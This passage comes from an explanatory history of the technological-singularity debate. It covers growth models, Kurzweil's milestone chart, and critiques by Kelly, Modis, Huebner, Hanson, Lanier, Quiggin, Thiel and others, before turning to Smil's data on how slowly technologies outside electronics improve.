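The philosopher Toby Ord drew the general distinction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He was studying AI systems that help build better ones, but the mathematics applies to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Let *A* be the level of the technology and d*A*/d*t* its rate of increase. The table compares three possible relations between them, with the constant *k* chosen so that the first doubling, from *A* = 2 to *A* = 4, takes ten years in each.

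| Equation | Type of growth | Years taken by successive doublings | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| d*A*/d*t* = *kA* | exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10, ... | never |
| d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A* | doubly exponential | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2, ... | never |
| d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, with *r* = 2 | singular | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, ... | 20 years |

In the second case, the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A*. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times shrink too slowly for their sum to converge. With any *r* above 1, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. Economists usually model growth using a power of *A*, where anything faster than exponential growth leads to a singularity, and Ord argues that this has led people to overlook the second case.

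Ord also points out that improvement comes in rounds, because each better machine has to be built before it can help to build the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a month of training or a year of factory construction, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. The level then stays finite at that date, no matter how much each round adds. Singular growth requires the rounds to shorten towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord therefore considers very rapid growth without a singularity the normal outcome of such feedback.

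Kurzweil claimed exponential growth for technology in general and doubly exponential growth for computing. Both the essay and the book state that growth rates will remain finite and will only look infinite to people without enhanced minds. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the *A* log *A* equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because it avoids infinity, and he doubted that anyone could get infinite information processing "from a finite world". Hutter uses a stricter definition of a singularity, infinite change in finite time, which Kurzweil's does not meet.

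### The chart of milestones

The main evidence that paradigm shifts come ever faster is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He chose important events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells through the printing press to the personal computer, and plotted how long ago each happened against the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

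Taken literally, a straight line on such a chart describes singular growth, not exponential growth. If the line rises at 45 degrees, the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the event's age. If that fraction is one half, events happened 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before the present. Growth therefore reaches infinity on the day from which the chartmaker counts backwards.

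The choice of events could produce the same line even if technology were not accelerating. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber shared the Extropians' suspicion that people remember recent events better, and Hutter repeats his warning about data selection in Kurzweil's plots. Suppose that important inventions appear at a steady rate, but a historian lists three from the last century, three from the nine centuries before it and three from the nine thousand years before those. The gaps between listed events then shrink in proportion to their age, and the chart shows a straight line. In the same book, Kurzweil anticipated part of this complaint and plotted fifteen lists from different sources, with similar results. This rules out a bias peculiar to him, but not one that all fifteen compilers share because they lived in the modern period.

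Even so, some acceleration over the very long run is hard to deny. Kurzweil observes that people who made stone tools saw hardly any technical change in a thousand years. A 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which Ord cites, offers better evidence because it uses population estimates, which do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Kremer found that population growth rates rose greatly over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. But the growth rate of world population peaked in 1963 and then fell.

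Kurzweil starts his story of increasing order at the beginning of the universe, but Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, found that the growth of complexity in the cosmos slowed over the first few billion years. If so, acceleration is at most a feature of life and technology, and a general law of evolving systems cannot guarantee that it will continue.

### Kelly's objection

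Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against the idea of an approaching singularity in "The Singularity Is Always Near", a 2006 essay on his website, The Technium. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical, but the vertical part is always at the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. If someone extends the chart by ten years and redraws it to fit the page, the part that looked vertical becomes flat and a new vertical part appears. An exponential curve has no special point, so anyone who lives through exponential growth can look back and conclude that the singularity is about to come. Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage". When he reposted the essay 20 years later, he added that people were still falling for the same illusion.

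Kelly also used the chart of milestones. Kurzweil's version stopped about 30 years before the present, so the journalist Kevin Drum had extended its line, which then put the singularity at the present moment. Kelly claimed that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is evenly spaced, as it is on another chart in his book. He had meant the milestone chart to show only that paradigm shifts had accelerated. He is right about the extension, and Kelly was wrong to treat the line as an exponential. But Kelly's example of Franklin also weakens the claim that paradigm shifts had accelerated. A chart limited to the few events before 1800 that modern compilers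 select would not have shown acceleration towards a break in that year. Franklin would have found one only by adding smaller events from his own lifetime, such as his lightning rod. If people of every period add such events, their choices produce the acceleration at the end of the chart.

Kurzweil accepted Kelly's main point that an exponential curve "looks the same everywhere". That is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's book, which said technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which growth becomes explosive. The position of the knee depends on the vertical scale chosen by whoever draws the chart.

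His better reply was that the same rate of growth can matter more at a higher level. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists noticed. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million in the same time, it changed ordinary life. The growth mattered because of its size relative to the limited number of people to connect, since the curve itself had no special point. A prediction of this kind therefore needs a threshold from outside the curve and an argument for choosing it. Human-level machine intelligence is such a threshold, but Kurzweil's billionfold criterion for 2045 is not.

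### One large S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, used the same kind of data to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected thirteen lists of milestones from the big bang to the present. Twelve came from other sources and one was his own, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. He looked for the milestones on which the lists agreed and defined the importance of each as the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. Because he assumed that all the milestones were equally important, one followed by 50 quiet years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by 100.

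Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve, the standard equation for an S-curve. In logistic growth, as *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains, the rate of progress depends both on the complexity already reached and on the fraction still to be discovered:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*(1 − *C*/*M*)

Here *C* is complexity and *M* is its upper limit. Growth is fastest when *C* is half of *M*, and then slows. Modis preferred the logistic curve because of the quality of the fit and "common sense", and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked.

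Data of this kind can hardly settle whether the growth is exponential or logistic. At its halfway point, the logistic curve has reached half the value of the exponential, so it is only one doubling behind. Nobody could see that difference on a chart that covers billions of years, and small errors in the dates or the choice of events could easily outweigh it. Modis appealed to the common-sense belief that everything has a limit. Kurzweil accepts this for each separate method and even for computation in the universe, but he puts the final limit more than a century away.

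The exponential and logistic curves predict different dates for future milestones, so we can test them against events. Updating *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* about 20 years later, Modis noted that the exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone already reached, comparable in importance to the internet, and expected the next between 2050 and 2052.

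If AI is the milestone he had expected for 2033, it came several years early. That counts against his timing, but the exponential required three milestones, and AI is only one. The result also depends on what he counts as a milestone. Someone who included the smartphone or cheap gene editing could easily find the other milestones the exponential required.

### Innovations per head

A longer list of smaller events leaves less room for such choices. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) uses 7,198 events since the Dark Ages, taken from a published history of science and technology. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval research centre, divided the number of events in each year by the world's population. The resulting rate of innovation rose until the nineteenth century and then declined, with his fitted curve peaking in 1873. US patents per head also rose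 and then fell, peaking in 1916. Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further inventions would be possible but not worth their cost. He estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of that limit in 2004 and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

The decline probably does not result from relying on one book. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's series has a correlation of 0.853 with another researcher's index, based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. The series also agrees with a version that divides the same events by the population of developed countries alone, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to population growth in countries that contribute few inventions. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, proposed a similar explanation, that the share of the world's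 people who produce innovations has fallen.

The number of innovations per head, however, is a poor measure of how fast technology improves. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations in total than the nineteenth. Multiplying his fitted rate by the population gives about 26 important events in 1900, 41 around 1980 and 36 in 2000. He also derived his limit by assuming that each event adds the same amount to the level of technology. Kurzweil argues in his essay that independent innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If every important innovation improves technology by the same percentage, a constant number per year is enough for exponential growth, even though the number per head falls as the population grows.

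In Charles Jones's 1995 economic theory, which Ord summarises, new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. A fixed number of researchers would then produce less than exponential growth. An exponentially growing number can sustain exponential growth, even though each researcher contributes a smaller percentage improvement than earlier ones did. The decline that Huebner found is therefore compatible with steady exponential progress, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

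Huebner's evidence for a limit is also weaker than his percentages suggest. For comparison, he fitted an exponential curve to the level of technology up to 1873 and extended it. That curve reaches about 90 percent of his limit in 2004, while the curve that levels off reaches 85 percent. The two curves still differed little when he wrote, and most of the slowdown was in his projection for later years.

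But the same figures are much stronger evidence against Kurzweil's doubling. If the rate of paradigm shifts doubled every decade, it would rise about a thousandfold in a century, while Huebner's total rose by about 40 percent between 1900 and 2000. Kurzweil could answer that recent innovations are more important than earlier ones, but Huebner suspected the reverse. He thought that minor improvements made up a larger share of the recent entries in his source, which lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions.

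The patent evidence is equally ambiguous. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reported that Huebner's patent rate had fallen to half its peak by 1985 but recovered to 75 percent of it by 1999. The futurist John Smart, who expected technology to keep accelerating, put the recovery at 95 percent of the 1914 peak in a review quoted in the MetaFilter post *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). A decline followed by this much recovery is not good evidence of an approaching limit, but the rate was still below its peak after more than 80 years, so it is not evidence of exponential acceleration either.

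Smart allowed that the decline might be partly real. He suggested that innovation by people naturally levels off as incomes rise, much as population growth does, because people who have what they need lose interest in technology and turn to personal growth. He expected machines to continue the acceleration because they would have no such reason to slow down. A list of events that people found worth recording can't easily test this, because it would omit many of the improvements machines make inside other machines. Huebner had also named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again, and he thought the limit might lie in the human brain instead of the economy.

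## Who in the futurist community objected, and why do the two sides differ?

Kelly, Modis and Huebner disputed the shape of the curve of technological progress. Other critics accepted that computing was advancing rapidly but doubted that the rest of the world would keep up. People inside the movement raised this second objection first, and some of them made forecasts that differed from Kurzweil's by only a few years.

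### The 1998 debate with Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the Extropians' email list, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the idea rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge answered them, and a two-week debate on the list followed.

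In his own comment, Hanson questioned the step from smarter machines to ever faster progress. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first, whereas the usual argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that the next improvement is no harder to find than the last. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Computers had been making chip engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the chips also became harder to design. Hanson added that a single jump in thinking speed produces a single jump in output. If an economy growing 3 percent a year suddenly doubles its output, it has gained 23 years of growth, but it may well keep growing at 3 percent afterwards.

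In the list posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains got no faster, and that processors had since become vastly faster with little effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers still supplied too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference, but that once they supplied most of it, laboratories might produce ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that society had always had more ideas than it could use. He granted that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years, but he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

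Growth of 41 percent a year would be fast enough for most people. Hanson did not object to very rapid growth itself. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits how much they invest, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He estimated from historical trends that the switch to the fast mode was about a century and a half away. A new technology could bring the switch forward only by greatly raising the return on investment.

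Max More, the founder of the Extropians, was sure that people would one day build a machine as intelligent as themselves but doubted that it would transform the world in weeks. Such a machine would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and companies. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, argued mathematically that a "resistive term" can remove any singularity. If d*A*/d*t* = *A*², for example, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. Subtracting *cA*³ from the right-hand side, where *c* is a small positive constant, makes *A* level off at 1/*c* instead. Vinge replied that he would like to see what form the resistance took, because some supposedly immovable barriers might be misconceptions.

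Vinge was better than most of his critics at imagining how he could be wrong. In a scenario he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips produces only linear progress in what they can do. Vinge said he would bet on this scenario if programmers went on engineering large systems piece by piece. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as animals. Trained neural networks fit his description of biological methods quite well, and their rapid progress began in about 2012, within the period he gave.

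The debate ended in some frustration. Hanson concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his views on how soon or how fast this would happen. Yudkowsky objected to treating the singularity as Vinge's theory. He saw Vinge as only "the person who noticed it" and thought the debate should be about what would happen on Earth.

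### Lanier and the failure of software

Jaron Lanier, who worked in the computer industry and helped invent virtual reality, attacked the whole outlook in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He listed six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The first four are philosophical, such as the view that people are only patterns of information. The fifth is that Moore's law will improve the quality of software as well as the quantity of computation. The sixth is that biology and physics will merge with computer science, so that the physical world becomes as easy to change as a program, perhaps by about 2020.

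Lanier accepted Moore's law. He thought a cheap computer a million times faster than his own might arrive in about 30 years, and that nobody could yet know what it would do. But he thought software had hardly improved. Ten years earlier, a program had needed an hour to index the files on his laptop. The same job ran overnight on his new laptop, even though it was far faster in every respect.

Lanier gave two reasons that apply beyond his laptop. First, the work often grows faster than the data. If the number of steps rises with the square of the number of files, then doubling both the files and the speed of the processor makes the job take twice as long. Second, the parts of a system improve at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so the connections became a bottleneck. He compared this to traffic in Manhattan, where he said trips had been quicker a century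 earlier, with horses.

He also thought software was inherently brittle, meaning that it breaks before it bends. He saw no sign that people could write an intelligent program, and said that more than a decade of attempts to evolve one by Darwinian methods had not improved software in general. Trained networks later overcame much of this difficulty, and they also tolerate messy input. His point about bottlenecks does not depend on how software is made, and others would make the same point about roads and laboratories.

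Kurzweil replied to Lanier at length in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, and accepted one of his six objections, that subjective experience matters. He gave his clearest answer on software two years later in a dialogue with More. In 1985, he said, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and by 2002 a far more accurate one with 100,000 words cost $50. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every year. At those rates, over 18 years programming productivity grows eightfold and computing power per dollar grows 260,000-fold. Both are exponential, but Lanier could fairly have taken the comparison as a concession that software improves much more slowly than hardware.

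### A surge instead of a wall

In their dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) tried to work out what they disagreed about. More distinguished three meanings of "singularity": a wall beyond which nobody can predict, a runaway machine intelligence that leaves people behind, and a surge. In a surge, progress accelerates and transforms human life within a historically short time, without ever becoming infinite. Different people may change at different times, and long life may well come before superhuman intelligence. More expected the surge, and Kurzweil said that his own mathematics implied at least that much.

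Their larger disagreement was over what might slow it down. More advised companies on new technology, and he had watched good software fail because nobody changed how the company worked. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists could see any effect on productivity in the mid-1990s. A curve might correctly describe the invention of a technology without showing much about its use. He expected different parts of technology and of human life to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". He had no model of these sources of delay and guessed that they might postpone the great transition by two years or by twenty.

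Kurzweil replied that people were adopting new technologies ever more quickly. He granted that fields outside information technology had a smaller exponent, but said it was "nonetheless positive" and that nanotechnology would eventually transform transport and energy too. This reply concedes most of the critics' case. Even growth of 1 percent a year has a positive exponent, so Kurzweil's forecast for these fields depends almost entirely on a transformation that makes them grow faster.

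Their dates were nevertheless close. Kurzweil had settled on about 2045, More's best guess was the middle of the century, and Kurzweil put the gap at perhaps five years. But More also gave a very wide range, from 2020 to 2100, because he trusted general trends more than dates.

### Quiggin's six-week book

The Australian economist John Quiggin's best evidence in *Singularity draft review* (2005) is that shipping had improved far less than communication over the past century. Kurzweil's American publisher mailed Quiggin *The Singularity Is Near*, and it took six weeks to arrive, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship to bring a new American book. Air freight would have been faster, but it would have cost as much as the book itself. For communication, his great-grandfather had only the telegraph, while Quiggin could download shelves full of books in minutes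 for a few cents.

He thought this reflected a general paradox. People whose lives centred on computers had seen recent decades as a time of unprecedented progress, but outside that narrow sector technological change had "slowed to a crawl", in some cases too slow to keep up with population growth. The average American spent more time in the car getting to shops and work than a generation earlier, and often travelled more slowly.

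Quiggin also described the usual reply, that new technology will make the old limits irrelevant. If people can copy their minds into computers and transmit them at the speed of light, slow cars don't matter. If they can assemble any object from atoms where they want it, nobody needs to ship goods. He found this largely unconvincing because it relies on technologies that do not exist to address a complaint about progress so far. Two decades after the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building machines atom by atom, Quiggin could see almost no products of the idea. He took only Moore's law seriously, and he allowed that cheap computation might spread through the economy, depending on how strongly demand for it responded to its price.

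His readers found a weakness in the example. One pointed out that the delay was legal and commercial, since a contract with a local publisher or permission to download the book would have removed it. Today a reader in Australia can buy and open such a book within a minute. This supports the singularitarians, because a digital book doesn't have to be shipped. But the ships did not become much faster, and only goods that consist of information can be delivered this way, so commuters and cement still have to travel.

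Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil in the same discussion, cited a hundred years of exponential growth in computing and physical limits too distant to matter much. That is a good answer to anyone who expects computers to stop improving soon, but Quiggin's complaint was about everything other than computing. He republished the review on his Substack in October 2026 under the title "The Singularity has been postponed".

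### Stross and the motives of engineers

Quiggin had recommended Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* as the best way to get a feel for the singularity, but in June 2011 Stross disappointed many of his readers by arguing against it. *Stross on Singularity*, a blog post by Hanson, quotes Stross's explanation that people kept taking him for a zealot who believed in "the rapture of the nerds", and that he wanted to set the record straight. Stross added that he could not prove his case. *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011) lists his three arguments, which concerned human-level AI, copying minds into computers and living in simulations.

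The first argument is about what people would want to build. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross described a useful AI as one that treats its owner's needs as its own and has no separate sense of self. He thought it was no more likely to make itself more intelligent and acquire different motives than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle" and ride off without you. He did not think copying minds was obviously impossible, but he expected bitter theological quarrels if it ever became practical. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his conclusion that there would be no exponential take-off, fast or slow, and that people would instead get "increasingly solicitous machines".

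Ramez Naam gave a similar reason in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, published on Stross's blog, although he taught at Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found. He wrote that hardly anyone was working on human-like AI because there was little incentive to do so. Companies have since found plenty of incentive, and their spending on general-purpose models has risen rapidly, so Naam's argument was a poor guide to what the industry would do. Stross's description of solicitous machines fits today's chatbots fairly well, but a machine does not need a sense of self to help design its successor if its owners ask it to.

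### The missing flying cars

Peter Thiel, who had helped to start the Singularity Summit, complained that progress had been disappointing in most fields of technology. In 2011 his investment firm, Founders Fund, published a manifesto with the line "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to Twitter's limit on message length. Thiel made the argument himself that year in "The End of the Future", an essay for *National Review*. He wrote that travel had become faster for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to jets, and then slowed down when airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003. He saw similar disappointments in energy and medicine, with computers as the large exception.

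Thiel blamed people more than nature for slow progress in physical technology, and he did not conclude that machine intelligence was impossible. He has often said that governments regulate physical technology heavily but have left computing almost unregulated. This differs importantly from Quiggin's observation. If physical technology is simply harder to improve than computing, smarter machines face the same difficulty, but if regulation is the cause, changing the law could speed up progress with existing technology.

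J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, worked out the second explanation in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). Engineers had flown workable flying cars by the mid-twentieth century, so he looked for what had stopped their development. He went back to Henry Adams, whose curve for coal had supposedly pointed to infinity by 2025. Hall calculated that the useful energy available to people had grown about 7 percent a year for some three centuries, but that US energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s. He then checked the technologies that science fiction writers had promised. Most of those that needed little energy, such as computing and communications, had arrived, while most of those that needed a lot of energy had not.

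Hall blamed the stagnation on hostile regulation of nuclear power, lawsuits against aircraft makers, and a culture that had come to see energy use as a vice. He also accused established scientists of using public money to keep out rival ideas, including Drexler's version of nanotechnology.

The history of small aircraft offers a partial test. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Congress limited manufacturers' liability for old aircraft that year, and shipments recovered to about 2,800 by 2000. So lawsuits probably caused some of the decline, but partly limiting liability restored only a small part of the market. The rise in oil prices in 1973 could also explain Hall's pattern, because lifting a person into the air takes a lot of energy whatever the laws are. Other countries with different courts and regulators did not get flying cars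 either, though many of them follow American practice in certifying aircraft.

Critics have since made the same complaint about later writers. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, Freddie deBoer repeats it as "bits are easy, atoms are hard" in reply to a writer who thought the singularity had already arrived.

### Do people generalise from their own industry?

Quiggin's paradox suggests that each side describes what it sees in its own work. Lanier had noticed that technologists were more vocal than natural scientists in predicting an imminent break. In the 1998 discussion, the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko added that people always focus on whatever is growing fastest. They had extrapolated population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed too, and then space travel. They turned to computer memory and speed before space travel had slowed. Vinge agreed,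 but answered that computation deserves special attention because it might plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and the others could not.

This seems right about groups, but it predicts individuals badly. Lanier, Allen and Naam all made their careers in computing, and Thiel made much of his money there. The same bias could also mislead the critics. An economist who has studied two centuries of American growth at around 2 percent a year has as much reason to expect that rate to continue as a chip designer has to expect another doubling.

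Some of the disagreement comes from how people read history. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that technology might eventually advance very far, and he credited Kurzweil with knowing that every exponential levels off. But Aaronson saw history as "a few fragile and improbable victories" against malice and stupidity, rather than as a steady advance with occasional hiccups, as Kurzweil did. Kurzweil had told More that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends. Charts of computer prices could not settle this disagreement, because the worst events Aaronson feared have not happened, and nobody would survive to record them if they did.

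### The religious reading

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine of the last days. Like other such doctrines, it predicts that a great event will soon sweep away the old order and offer believers eternal life. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil's hopes of living indefinitely and of bringing back his dead father. More, who had no religion, worried about this resemblance in 2002. He thought talk of throwing away all the old rules in the blink of an eye came close to promising a "Future Rapture", and he already knew life-extension enthusiasts who neither exercised nor ate well because they expected medicine to rescue them. He called such people passive singularitarians. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist writer, said on the Extropians' list in October 2000 that there was an awful amount of badly thought-out material of this kind, some of it his own.

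Kurzweil suggested in reply to More that people may long for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", and that religions had hijacked the real thing. More answered that this seemed to require a designer who had planted the longing, and he saw no evidence of one.

Kurzweil gave a better reply in *The Singularity Is Near*. He acknowledged the similarity to religion but said he had not been looking for a substitute for it. He had begun to study trends because an inventor has to know what components will be available when a product is ready to sell. Other singularitarians could point out that their version does not guarantee salvation. Vinge thought the event might destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky's definition required people to work for a good outcome. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, criticised Kurzweil for caring only about predicting the Singularity and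 never about steering it, which is nearly More's complaint about passivity.

Vinge was unusually frank about his own motives, and suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He also noticed that Yudkowsky claimed the singularity was both good and inevitable, a combination that had served many successful ideologies, but he added that sometimes both claims are true. Suspicions about a forecaster's motives seem a good reason to check the arithmetic, but they don't settle whether it is right.

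### Forecasts within a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that the predicted dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar pattern among people who expected a singularity. In 2007 Kevin Kelly generalised this into the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just before the latest date at which the forecaster could still be alive to benefit.

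The forecasts covered so far in this history give the law mixed support. When a forecaster gave a range, the table uses its last year. For More and Hanson, it uses their central estimates.

| Forecaster | Born | Forecast made | Date | Forecaster's age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1916 | 1965 | 2000 | 84 |
| Vinge | 1944 | 1993 | 2030 | 86 |
| Hanson | 1959 | 1998 | about 2150 | about 190 |
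| Moravec | 1948 | 1999 | 2050 | 102 |
| More | 1964 | 2002 | about 2050 | 86 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2005 | 2045 | 97 |

Vinge, Good and More fit the pattern surprisingly well. Kurzweil fits only if medicine extends his life, as he expects. More said he would be in his eighties or nineties by the date he predicted, and that he hoped he was being too pessimistic. He clearly wanted to live to see the singularity, but he predicted a later date than Kurzweil, who is sixteen years older. Six well-known people are far too few to support a conclusion, and choosing others could change the result.

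Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran a larger test in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. Where they could establish the forecaster's age, they compared the predicted date with the forecaster's expected date of death. Contrary to Kelly's law, the predictions did not cluster just before death. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts did this as much as amateurs, and forecasters whose predictions had already failed had done it too.

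This counts against the law as Kelly stated it. Hope could still influence the forecasts, since 20 years ahead is within the lifetime of most adults who make them. But there are more ordinary reasons to choose such a date. It is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that nobody will soon hold the forecaster to it. The habit of predicting about 20 years ahead also undermines the technical derivations more than Kelly's law does. If people in different decades with different hardware all arrive at about 20 years, their calculations probably have little effect on the date they predict.

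### AI insiders and economists

The old disagreement is now between people who build AI and people who study economic growth. Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, has collected forecasts of how much AI will add to growth, and AI insiders expect far more than economists do. In August 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published an article on the disagreement, "Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?"

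Two estimates show how wide the gap can be. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.66 percent in total over ten years. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, thought the economy might plausibly come to grow by 30 percent a year, though they warned against high confidence. A decade of such growth would make the economy nearly 14 times as large.

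Most of that gap comes from the different questions they asked. Acemoglu estimated that, of the tasks AI could already help with, companies would profitably automate those worth 4.6 percent of the economy within ten years. He multiplied this by an average cost saving of about 14 percent, which gives 0.66 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu asked what would follow if machines could replace people in nearly all work. The growth each side predicts depends on these assumptions rather than on whether theforecaster is an economist or a programmer. Hanson, an economist, also got very rapid growth in 1998 when he made the same assumption as Erdil and Besiroglu.

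Profession seems to matter mainly because it shapes what people assume about how many tasks machines will be able to do. People who watch models improve every few months expect that number to keep growing, while economists tend to work from existing measurements. But some disagreement remains even when both sides imagine the same machines, because economists give more weight to the tasks those machines still couldn't do.

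## How fast have technologies outside electronics improved?

Quiggin's slow parcel and Thiel's missing flying cars are single examples, which a singularitarian could counter with others. Engineers and economists have compiled long-run data on farming, energy, transport and manufacturing. Most of these fields have improved far more slowly than computing, but many have improved exponentially, at a fairly steady percentage a year.

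### Smil's rates

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who has written dozens of books on energy and food, argued in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that the success of the microchip had given people false hopes for other technologies. He calculated how fast several basic technologies had improved over many decades. The doubling times in the table are derived from his rates.

| Technology and measure | Period | Change per year | Doubling time |
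|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, US yield per acre | since 1950 | 2 percent | 35 years |
| Steam turbogenerators, efficiency | 1900 to 2000 | 1.5 percent | 46 years |
| Indoor lighting, light per watt | 1881 to 2014 | 2.6 percent | 27 years |
| New US cars, miles per gallon | 1973 to 2014 | 2.5 percent | 28 years |
| Steel, energy used per tonne | 1950 to 2010 | −1.7 percent | 41 years to halve |
| Intercontinental travel, speed | 1900 to 1958 | 5.6 percent | 12 years |
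| Intercontinental travel, speed | since 1958 | almost none | |
| Microchips, components per chip | Moore's law | 46 percent | 18 months |

Smil used continuous rates, where a quantity growing at rate *r* multiplies by e^(*rt*) in *t* years and doubles in ln 2 / *r* years. A continuous rate is close to the ordinary yearly percentage when growth is slow, but noticeably lower when growth is fast. His 46 percent for Moore's law means a doubling every 18 months, or growth of 59 percent from one year to the next. If chips doubled only every two years, as Tuomi's figures suggest, the continuous rate is 35 percent. Smil put most gains outside electronics between 1.5 and 3 percent a year, so chips improved roughly 12 to 30 times as fast.

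Travel between continents is the most striking case because its speed once rose quickly. Large ocean liners made about 35 kilometres an hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 made 885 in 1958. If that trend had continued, airliners would have reached the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 28,000 kilometres an hour, by around 2020. Instead, the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707.

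Other technologies have stalled in the same way. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven data series. They contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of them decades long. AI Impacts was looking for examples of progress stopping and judged the curves by eye, so its count cannot be used to estimate how often a typical technology stalls.

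Growth in corn yields may be slowing too. According to the US Department of Agriculture, American farmers harvested 171 bushels per acre in 2014 and about 186 in the record year of 2025, a rise of 0.8 percent a year. Weather makes the trend over any single decade unreliable, but since the 1950s yields have risen by a roughly constant number of bushels per acre each year, so the percentage growth rate has fallen.

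Smil's choice of measures favours his conclusion somewhat, because several of them are efficiencies, which have a ceiling. The best gas-fired power stations already turn more than 60 percent of their heat into electricity, so that figure can never double. He also chose the technologies himself, and a larger sample might have given a different result.

### Steady percentages in 62 technologies

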